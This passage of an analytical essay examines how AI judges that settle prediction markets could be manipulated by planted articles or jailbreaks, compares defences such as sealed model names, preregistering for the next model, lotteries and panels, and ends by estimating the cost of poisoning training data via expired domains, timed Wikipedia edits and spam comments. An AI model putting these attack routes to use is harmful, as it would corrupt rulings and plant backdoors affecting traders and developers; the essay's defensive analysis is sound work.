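| 10 | $0.05 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | $0.50 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | $5 | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | $25 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

After ten attempts per model, the two cases look the same. An organiser who tries a few attacks on each candidate and sees a success rate of 1 in 1,000 can't tell whether a patient attacker will almost always succeed or will usually fail.

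The example also assumes that an input that works in private will work again when the judge makes the real decision. The attacker can rerun the input to check that it didn't work by chance, but the judge will see genuine news that didn't exist during the rehearsal. If a rehearsed input succeeds live only 30 percent of the time, 5,000 private attempts give the attacker a 30 percent chance of success rather than 99 percent.

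Freezing a model lets an attacker keep using any flaw they find. Suppose each monthly update to an ordinary hosted model has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of breaking a given attack. An attack found in March would then have a 21 percent chance (0.8⁷) of still working in October. On a frozen model, the same input would certainly still work.

### How large the prize is

An attacker can win only a limited amount in a single market, because they have to find people to bet against. Suppose "yes" trades at 30 cents in the bridge market, and the attacker buys 20,000 contracts at an average of 35 cents, since the purchases push up the price. The contracts cost $7,000 and pay $20,000 if the ruling is "yes". Suppose also that the bridge has a 30 percent chance of opening on time and that, if it doesn't, a planted article still leads to a "yes" ruling half the time. The total chance of "yes"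 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The contracts pay $13,000 on average, for an expected profit of $6,000 before the costs of the attack.

The rehearsal may cost only $25 of that, and the attacker can wait for it to succeed before buying any contracts. Getting an article into one of the two newspapers the judge may consult could cost thousands, or be impossible. In this market, the choice of sources therefore deters an attack more than the cost of searching for a flaw does.

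People attack settlement systems when the sums are large enough. Kota cites 41 attacks in 2022 on oracles, which supply blockchains with facts from outside. These attacks cost decentralised finance more than $400 million. Polymarket alone handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025.

UMA's designers tried to make corrupting the vote cost more than anyone could gain from it. The cheap tokens described earlier cast doubt on whether they succeeded, but at least a token has a market price. Kota also describes a scheme by Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, in which the bribe needed to corrupt the network grows faster than its operators' combined deposits. A frozen judge offers no such protection, because nobody knows what it would cost to find a flaw in it, and that cost doesn't rise when people bet more. An organiser could cap the bets, but would have to guess where to set the cap.

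### One judge for many markets

An attack can become more profitable when many markets use the same judge. The attacker pays for the search once and can use a general flaw, such as undue trust in a certain style of writing, in every market that depends on that model. A search that costs $50,000 loses money if the flaw earns $6,000 in one market, but makes a $10,000 profit if it earns that much in each of ten.

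Andrew Hall's advice to settle on well-tested defaults, published by a16z crypto, would therefore let an attacker who found one flaw in the default judge profit from many markets. That flaw could be valuable for as long as people keep using the judge, so it could be worth searching for even if a flaw in an obscure model used for one small market might never be.

A standard model also gets more testing, because far more researchers and traders have a reason to examine a model used by a thousand markets than one used by a single market. Using many different models may also protect markets less than it appears to. Kota found that three models from different developers tended to err on the same questions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. These were ordinary mistakes rather than responses to an attack, but the overlap suggests that many models share some weaknesses.

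Testing is more useful before the organiser commits to a model, when a reported flaw is a reason to choose another one. Reporting a flaw during the notice period also helps attackers exploit it, unless the organiser has a way to respond. Another weakness of Hall's plan to build a track record on low-stakes contracts is that someone who discovers a valuable flaw during the trial has good reason to save it until the stakes rise. A clean record in small markets is therefore weak evidence about how the model will perform in large ones.

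### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long argued against relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the point as "the enemy knows the system". By this standard, an AI judge is unsafe if its safety depends on keeping its name secret.

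But Kerckhoffs's principle still requires a secret key. An army can let everyone study its cipher because the key is random and replaceable. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) explains the difference in terms of game theory. When a cipher follows the principle, the attacker knows the type of system but not its secret, whereas security by obscurity tries to hide the type as well. An AI judge with public weights, prompt and sources hides neither, and it has no key that the organiser could change after an attack. The principle is a good design standard, but publishing a system that falls short of it doesn't make the system safer.

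The computer scientists Peter Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the lesson to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find, but they object that designers come to depend on the secrecy, and that outsiders who might have found and helped fix the flaws never get the chance. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open software is safer only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. People can study a frozen model, but its developer can't repair the committed version without changing it.

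The same problem limits a recent mathematical argument for openness. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models well-meaning and malicious hackers who each choose a system to search for flaws. Examining a closed system takes money or effort, while examining an open one takes neither. Malicious hackers are more willing to spend that money or effort because they usually gain more from a discovery, which they can exploit or sell. Closed systems therefore attract a higher proportion of malicious hackers. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

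In their model, it matters who finds a flaw first because a well-meaning finder gets it fixed. The flaw remains in a frozen judge, so a malicious hacker who finds it second can still use it. The theorem better supports choosing a model that researchers have already had years to examine than announcing one and hoping they will examine it during the notice period.

### Strategic classification

Strategic classification studies decision rules that people can see and adapt to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant studies the rule and may alter their input, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so changing a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury tries to give the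 ruling that the unaltered input deserved.

One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family values a place at the price of 50 books. If the school announces a threshold of 100, families with just over 50 books will buy the rest. If it announces 150 instead, only families with more than 100 will think a place is worth the extra books, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. Publishing the rule doesn't make it less accurate, but many families who already had more than 100 books have to buy more that they don't need.

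Hardt and colleagues tested a method of this kind on review spam from a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the researchers' estimates of the spammers' costs were quite inaccurate.

The organiser of the bridge market can similarly set a stricter standard, for example by requiring both newspapers to report that traffic is crossing. That works against manipulation whose cost the organiser can estimate. But an odd phrase that sways the model takes almost no effort to add, and the organiser doesn't know which phrases will work. Even a Jury that knows every cost may be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs that behave like the price of books, but prove that for costs in general even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that researchers don't expect an efficient method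 to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the search for a global optimum as intractable.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows people's costs. The decision-maker faces people one at a time and adjusts the rule as they respond. An organiser could learn this way between markets and choose a better judge for the next one, but not during a market, because the judge is already frozen.

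Keeping the rule secret can also backfire. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) measures the "price of opacity," which is a rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. A small mistake about the rule can make this difference large. Suppose the school hides its bar of 150 books and parents conclude from gossip that it is 145. Families with between 100 and 145 books will buy enough to reach 145, and the school will reject them all, although it wanted every one of their children.

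In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the decision rule secret could make decisions much less accurate, and that it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. They also found cases in which secrecy made decisions more accurate. Their argument against secrecy is strongest where honest people adapt to the rule, as they would in a grant round. A transport ministry doesn't word its announcements to suit a betting market's judge, so keeping the bridge market's judge secret would do little harm of this kind.

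### Whether it helps to move first

Jury and Contestant play a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Commitment usually helps the side that makes it. A tax office that commits to auditing one return in five may deter cheating by people who would otherwise expect no audits. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible action, does at least as well as in the game where both sides move at once. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, put the result in a more general framework.

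This result doesn't apply directly to an organiser who names one model. The tax office announces how often it will audit but not whom, while the organiser announces the outcome of the draw. The theorem also compares two games with the same payoffs and possible moves, but a notice period gives the attacker extra moves by allowing rehearsals. And to choose the best commitment, the leader has to foresee how the follower will respond to each one, which an organiser who doesn't know a model's flaws can't do.

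To see how much this ignorance matters, suppose there are two candidate models, exactly one of which has a flaw, and the attacker has time to study only one. If the attacker studies the flawed model, they always find the flaw, and the attack then always works.

- If the organiser knows which model is sound, they can name it in public and the attack never succeeds. The announcement costs nothing.
- If the organiser doesn't know and keeps the choice secret, the attacker studies the right model half of the time, and that model is flawed half of the time. The attack succeeds in one case out of four.
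- If the organiser doesn't know and names a model, the attacker studies that one, and the attack succeeds in one case out of two.

Economists have found other games in which moving first is a disadvantage. In Gal-Or (1987), *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, the leading firm knows something about demand, and its rival can infer it from how much the leader produces. The rival does better than the leader under a wide range of conditions. Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Flexibility in a Stackelberg leadership with differentiated goods*, study a leader who must act while uncertain about demand, which is closer to the organiser's position. If the two firms' products are different enough, the follower can earn more than the leader even when the uncertainty is small. Both results compare the leader with the follower, not with what the leader would have earned by waiting,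 so they don't prove that an organiser should avoid naming the model in advance.

In the example with two models, the organiser can bring the risk back down to one in four by announcing that a coin toss on the day of the decision will choose between them. This commits the organiser to a procedure instead of a model, and it works only if the attacker lacks the time to study both models. Given ten months, the attacker could study both, find the flawed one, and succeed whenever the coin picked it, which is again half of the time.

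## The case for committing to a procedure instead of a named model

An organiser can give up control over the choice of judge without telling attackers which model to study. The coin toss between two models is the simplest way to do this. In more elaborate versions, the organiser seals the model's name in advance, waits for a model that doesn't exist yet, draws from a list, combines several models, or lets outsiders supply them.

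People who want the exact model named have a strong general reply, which is that the name helps traders predict how a dispute will be settled. After Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on the result, and a16z crypto describes the dilemma over whether to settle them by the official announcement or by the consensus of credible reporting. One model might defer to the government and another to the press. Traders who know which model will rule can ask it about a similar invented election before they bet and, as Andrew Hall puts it, "price in its foibles". If they don't know, they are betting partly on how an unknown judge will read the rules.

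### Sealing the name

Vitalik Buterin has suggested delayed publication as a compromise between secrecy and openness. For the bridge market, the organiser would pick a model, write its exact version, prompt and settings in a file, add a long random string, and post only the file's hash on opening day. After the ruling, the organiser would publish the file so that anyone could check that it matches the hash. According to Kota, UMA's voters already do something similar when they submit sealed votes and reveal them later.

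The random string is needed to keep an attacker from working out the judge from the hash. There are perhaps a few dozen plausible judges, so without the string an attacker could write out the file for each one, hash them all in under a second, and see which hash matched. A random string of 256 bits adds more possibilities than any computer could try.

The seal prevents a later swap just as effectively as a public announcement, provided that the organiser can post only one hash. Otherwise they could seal ten models and open whichever one gave the answer they wanted. Even with one hash, they could run the sealed model in October, dislike its ruling, and claim to have lost the file. A large deposit that the organiser forfeits if they don't produce the file would discourage this.

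The seal raises the cost of rehearsal for outside attackers, but not by much. At half a cent per ruling, 5,000 attempts on one model cost $25, and the same number on each of twenty candidates costs $500. Planting twenty different articles would be much harder, so secrecy protects the market mainly when an attacker can plant only one article and it has to work on a model they can't identify. The protection also weakens if an organiser keeps choosing the same judge, because attackers can soon guess which one it will be.

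Insiders know the model's name from the start and can profit from it without attacking anything. Suppose traders give the bridge a 30 percent chance of opening fully before the deadline and another 20 percent chance of opening only to buses. A "yes" contract is worth 30 cents if a strict judge counts only the full opening, and 50 cents if a lenient judge counts both. If traders consider the two judges equally likely, the contract trades at about 40 cents. An employee who knows that the sealed judge is lenient can then buy a 50-cent contract for 40 cents.

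This is the best argument against sealing the model's name. If the organiser had announced the lenient judge, any trader could have tested it with a story about a bus lane, and the price would already have been close to 50 cents. Sealing the name hides that information from honest traders but not from the people the commitment was meant to restrain.

### Waiting for the next model

An organiser has no secret to leak if the AI model that will act as judge doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) designed such a commitment for scientists in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. P-hacking means trying many ways of analysing the same data and reporting only the one that gives the desired result. Scientists who use a language model to label their data can do this by rewording the prompt or changing the temperature until the labels produce the result they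 want.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. It works poorly here because the model is already available, so a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in private and then preregister the best one. An attacker with a copy of a named judge can likewise test many inputs in private and then submit the one that works best.

The protocol of Thomas and colleagues has four steps:

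1. The researcher settles the whole procedure on existing models.
2. The researcher publicly registers the prompt, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a developer releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on the first one.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a third party to apply it to any new release. It can name model families and set a price range, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum share of unusable answers. It should also cover what happens when a new family appears.

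The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so presumably AI wrote none of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs.

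The researchers tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, running each task in 11 configurations. One configuration added a hint to the prompt that polished wording suggests AI, and another put ten items in a single request. They counted a hack as successful if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI, or called the second day lower in at least 53 percent of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

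| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2–83.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | not given |

The researchers followed their own protocol in the preregistered test. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, only one, a food-diary prompt at a very high temperature, also worked on Grok 4.20. But four hacks that had failed on GPT 5.4 succeeded on Grok 4.20. A researcher who could choose a configuration after the release would have found one that worked, so using a newer model would not have provided protection without committing first.

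The researchers also found that the protocol still blocks at least 60 percent of hacks when a cheat chooses more carefully, registering either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that has worked most often in the past. If only one company's models are eligible, it blocks at least half, though some of those samples are very small. Real effects held up on a different model about as well as they did in a repeat on the same model.

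### From cheating researchers to attackers

In the food-diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, or 24 percent, crossed the 53 percent threshold. A configuration that had just crossed it did so again on the next model 27 percent of the time, so success on one model barely helped predict success on the next. Many of these hacks were probably luck, which doesn't carry over between models. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31 percent of the time.

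The peer reviews are more informative about real weaknesses. Only 12 percent of all combinations succeeded in the peer reviews, but 26 percent of the successful hacks worked again on the next model. Four of the six hacks that worked again involved giving the model ten reviews at once. That weakness appeared in Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in succession, so a real flaw can recur in models from different companies.

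The bigger difference is that the study was about researchers who tune their settings and didn't test attackers who look for inputs that transfer. Someone attacking the bridge market could try each article on every commercially available model and keep only the articles that fool nearly all of them. Such an article is more likely to work on the next release than a prompt that happened to suit GPT 5.4.

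Even so, the protocol could prevent such an attacker from testing articles on the model that will make the decision. The organiser could save copies of the permitted sources when the deadline passes on 1 October 2027, and then use the first eligible model released afterwards. By the time anyone could test an article on that model, it would be too late to publish one and have it included in the saved copies. This would delay payment to the winners. For a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next model would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5, with the longest gap over the winter holidays.

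Data poisoning becomes easier, though, because attackers have months to act before the future model finishes training. If the procedure names a single company, they also know whose training data to target. They are less sure when several companies' models are eligible, but one web page can end up in several companies' training data. Poisoning was hardly a risk in the preregistered test, because a model released six days after the announcement had almost certainly finished most of its training.

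The eligibility rule can also cause disputes. Thomas and colleagues excluded models labelled "mini" or "lite" but included two labelled "Fast", and they had to skip two Google models that gave too few usable answers about the diaries. Scientists can accept such choices, but in a market worth millions, the losing side would contest them. An employee of a model developer might also know the release date in advance, or even be able to change it.

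Researchers disagree about whether to leave the choice of model open. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which appeared in the same month, proposes a template that locks the model identifier, the generation settings and the exact prompt. To guard against private tuning, it requires researchers to disclose pilot tests, which depends on their honesty. Organisers of AI-judged markets are divided over the same question. Locking the identifier prevents a later switch of models, while waiting for the next model makes rehearsal much less useful.

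Supporters of a named model can point to the study's data. With the plainest prompt, the share of pairs in which a model called the second day lower ranged from 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under a procedure, traders would have to bet for ten months without knowing where in such a range their judge would fall. A minimum benchmark score would keep out weak models, but traders still wouldn't know whether a bus lane counts as an opening.

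### Drawing lots

The organiser can publish a list of, say, five frozen models, along with the prompt and the sources, so that traders can test every possible judge. When the deadline passes, the organiser saves copies of the sources and then uses a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of the next state lottery, to draw one model from the list. This way the organiser can't steer the choice, and no insider knows it in advance.

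Suppose an attacker has an article that always fools one of the *n* models on the list. With probability *s*, the flaw is common to all of them, and otherwise only that one model has it. The attack then succeeds with probability

s + (1 − s)/n

If the models never share flaws (*s* = 0), drawing from a list of five reduces the attacker's chance from 100 to 20 percent. If they share flaws half the time, the chance is 60 percent with a list of five and 52.5 percent with a list of twenty. If they always share flaws, the draw doesn't reduce the attacker's chance.

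An attacker with enough time could also prepare a separate article for each model. Rehearsing on five models would cost only $125 at the earlier price, five times as much as rehearsing on one. Getting five articles into the permitted sources would be harder.

The objection about quirks is weaker here because traders can inspect the whole list, but the price they pay still reflects an average across the models on it. With equal numbers of strict and lenient judges on the list, the bridge contract would trade at 40 cents until the draw and then move to 30 or 50, so traders who wanted to bet on a bridge would also be betting on which judge is drawn. The organiser could avoid this by listing only models that interpret the rules alike. However, the draw deters attackers only if the models fail in different ways, and models that reason alike may well share flaws too.

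### Asking several models at once

In a panel, every model on the list gives a ruling, and the majority decides. Suppose a planted article has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one model. If three models err independently, the chance that it fools at least two of them is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6 percent. With nine independent models, the chance that it fools a majority falls to 9.9 percent.

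Suppose the models share flaws, so that with probability ρ they all react to the article in the same way, and otherwise they react independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then ρ.

| Correlation between errors | False majority, 3 models | False majority, 9 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.56 | 26.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The value 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

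A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For those three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would count as more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would have produced less than one such case. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and clearly better on two others.

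Mixing strong and weak models makes the judges on a panel more independent of each other. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same benchmark the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. An organiser may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary questions to get a panel that is harder to fool with a single text.

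Kota's test on settled Kalshi markets gives the most direct evidence for this use. Three models were each right about 82 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right 82.9 percent of the time, or 83.4 percent when votes were weighted by each model's stated confidence. The majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong in 63 to 77 percent of cases.

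Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and accuracy was only 76 percent. Kota blames confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but the revisions almost cancelled out, with 45 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The models must have been less accurate in that run before they saw one another's arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about debate.

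Disagreement among the three models was more useful as a warning, since the majority was right only 58 percent of the time when they split. When all three agreed and were highly confident, which happened in 47 percent of the markets, they were right 98 percent of the time. Kota suggests settling those markets automatically and sending the rest to people.

An attacker would then have to fool all three models. If each model has a 30 percent chance of being fooled, with a correlation of 0.56, an attacker would fool all three 18 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for at least two. But an article that fools only one or two models forces a human review, which happens in a further 28 percent of cases. This would suit a trader who expects to persuade or bribe the reviewers.

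All these correlations were measured on ordinary questions. A text tuned to one model's quirks may fool the other models less often than an ambiguous news report does. If so, panels would protect better against attacks than against ordinary errors.

Supporters of naming the model have little reason to object to a published panel, since its members are also named in advance. Traders can run the whole panel before they bet and learn its quirks, though at several times the cost of running one model. Attackers can rehearse on it too, so a panel with a fixed membership lacks the secrecy that the other procedures are meant to preserve.

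### Letting outsiders supply the models

Buterin proposes info finance as an alternative to a single AI judge. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which the designer starts from a fact they want to know and builds a market to draw that information out of its participants. For decisions by AI, this means an open market to which anyone can contribute a model. Anyone can also trigger a spot check, which a human jury evaluates, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes Buterin calling this approach "inherently more robust" than hardcoding one model. He argues that it provides a variety of models at any moment and rewards both their suppliers and outside speculators for spotting and correcting flaws.

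For example, a fund might receive 1,000 applications. Outsiders submit models that score all of them. A human jury then scores 100 applications chosen at random, and the scores from the models that come closest to the jury's determine the outcome of the other 900. The fund's sponsor pays the jurors and funds the prizes for the best models. In a prediction market, trading fees could cover both costs.

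Random checks alone would miss many attacks, so it matters that anyone can demand a check. If five of the 1,000 applications contain a jailbreak that works, the jury's sample has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one. Suppose a challenger puts down $100, loses it if the jury upholds the model's decision, and otherwise gets it back with $300 from a deposit by the model's supplier. The challenger can then expect to make money if they think the jury is more than 25 percent likely to agree with them.

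The organiser has to follow the competition's rules and can't pick the winning model. A jailbreak is harder to use because it has to work on models the attacker may never have seen, and suppliers can repair or replace a model when someone finds a flaw, which nobody can do with a frozen version. But with open entry, an attacker could copy a good public model, alter it to favour one friend's application, and enter it. The altered model would agree with the jury on almost every application, and a random sample of 100 applications would include the friend's only one time in ten.

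The jury also becomes a target. Applicants can lobby or bribe its members, and jurors in a prediction market may have their own bets, as many UMA voters do. Like the token holders in Gensyn's dispute layer, the jurors make the final decision, so the design still needs people whom both sides trust.

According to ForkLog, Sreeram Kannan of EigenLayer replied to Buterin with a different problem. He argued that markets are a weak tool for funding decisions because there is often no objective answer, even in hindsight, about what deserves money. Almost everyone will eventually know whether the bridge opened, so observers can check the jury's decision against the facts. A grant round has no such facts, so the prize goes to whichever model best predicts the jurors' opinions, including their prejudices.

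The objection about quirks applies most strongly to this design when it is used in a betting market. The models can change until the last day, and traders would have to predict both which model will win and what a jury that may overrule it will do. Hall accepts that people will have to decide which models to trust and how to handle obvious errors, but he wants them to set rules in advance instead of judging case by case. A jury that anyone can ask to review a single ruling would be judging case by case. Grant applicants have less need to predict the judge's behavior because they don't trade on the outcome, but the question Kannan leaves unanswered matters most to them.

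## What it costs to get poisoned text into a future model

Andrew Hall's proposal for a16z crypto assumes that poisoning the training data of a future AI judge would be slow, expensive and uncertain. The difficulty depends mainly on how many poisoned documents a model must be trained on before its behaviour changes, and how many an attacker must publish to get that many into its training data. Researchers have now estimated both, though mostly for simple kinds of poisoning.

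### A fixed share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If attackers needed such a share, large models would be very hard to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). An attacker would then have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 6.5 million documents.

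*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways for an attacker to get data into a training set without guessing which pages a developer will collect. Researchers had also doubted that this was possible.

One way to poison training data is to buy expired domains. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of an address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put up a different picture. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large datasets. They bought several such domains, left them empty, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. This works less well on text collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages,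 because the archive stores the pages themselves, and someone who buys a domain later can't change the stored copy.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before it takes one of the snapshots that developers train on. Wikipedia made these on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software copied the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false sentence inserted shortly before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live article. By a conservative estimate, 6.5 percent of such edits would end up in the snapshot, although Carlini and colleagues expected bans and limits on editing to stop anyone from doing this on a large scale.

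The researchers told the maintainers of the affected datasets before publishing. Six of the ten image datasets now come with hashes, which let developers detect changed images. They also suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day before releasing it, because volunteers undo about 90 percent of bad edits within a day but only half within five minutes.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

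To test the assumption about shares directly, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until they saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

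The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this roughly offsets the dilution from the extra clean text.

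The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing assistant so that it would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results suggest that poisoning a large model does not require enormous resources. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the attacker needs 250 documents instead of 155,000, and a language model could write them in minutes. Even through Wikipedia, at a success rate of 6.5 percent, the attacker would need only about 3,850 edits to place all 250.

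Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the attack's output because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. In the bridge market, the attacker's "yes" contracts wouldn't pay out if the judge produced random characters. The settlement might stall, which would help only a trader who expected to lose. To profit from a false ruling, the attacker needs the judge to give a plausible but wrong answer.

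### More complicated behaviour

Two later experiments suggest that more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples. More clean data did not protect the model, as Souly and colleagues also found in their experiments.

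Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a command in pretraining data that would download and run an attacker's program. They then put the models through ordinary post-training and counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, no test prompt succeeded at any model size they tested.

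| Planted behaviour | Stage | Too few | What a larger number achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | 250 worked at every size |
| Hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | About 1,000 often worked |
| Harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | 50,000 worked on 20.8% of prompts in one model with 1.7 billion parameters |

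The last row is uncertain. The same 50,000 documents worked on only 0.6 percent of prompts for a smaller model and 0.8 percent for a larger one, and each figure comes from a single training run. Repeated runs with a larger dose gave very different results, so the experiment doesn't establish how many documents are enough.

The documents also differed in length, averaging about 200 tokens in Hu and colleagues' experiment and 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. This means 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones. Yet with 2,500 documents, the fully trained models produced the command on at most 1.7 percent of prompts, so length can't account for the whole difference. A command may be harder to learn than gibberish, or post-training may remove more of the learned behavior.

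A planted preference is closer to what someone betting on the bridge would want. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on short exchanges that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They set the dose as a share of the data rather than a number of documents. For their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the smallest dose works out to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 exchanges. That was enough to shift the model's preference before post-training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same number of exchanges would shift a much larger model.

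### From a comment box to a training set

An attacker can publish text on many websites without owning any of them. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, where software can post the same kind of message on thousands of pages. They estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data by following it through three steps.

Researchers began with 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran the software that extracts plain text from web pages. It kept 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set, which remove pages that are oddly formatted, repetitive, not in English, or low quality. Only 5.5 percent of the remaining comments survived.

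The chance of passing all three steps is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. An attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts to get *n* documents into the training set, where *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 190,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | About 6,500 |
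| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | About 4,600 |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% | About 250 |

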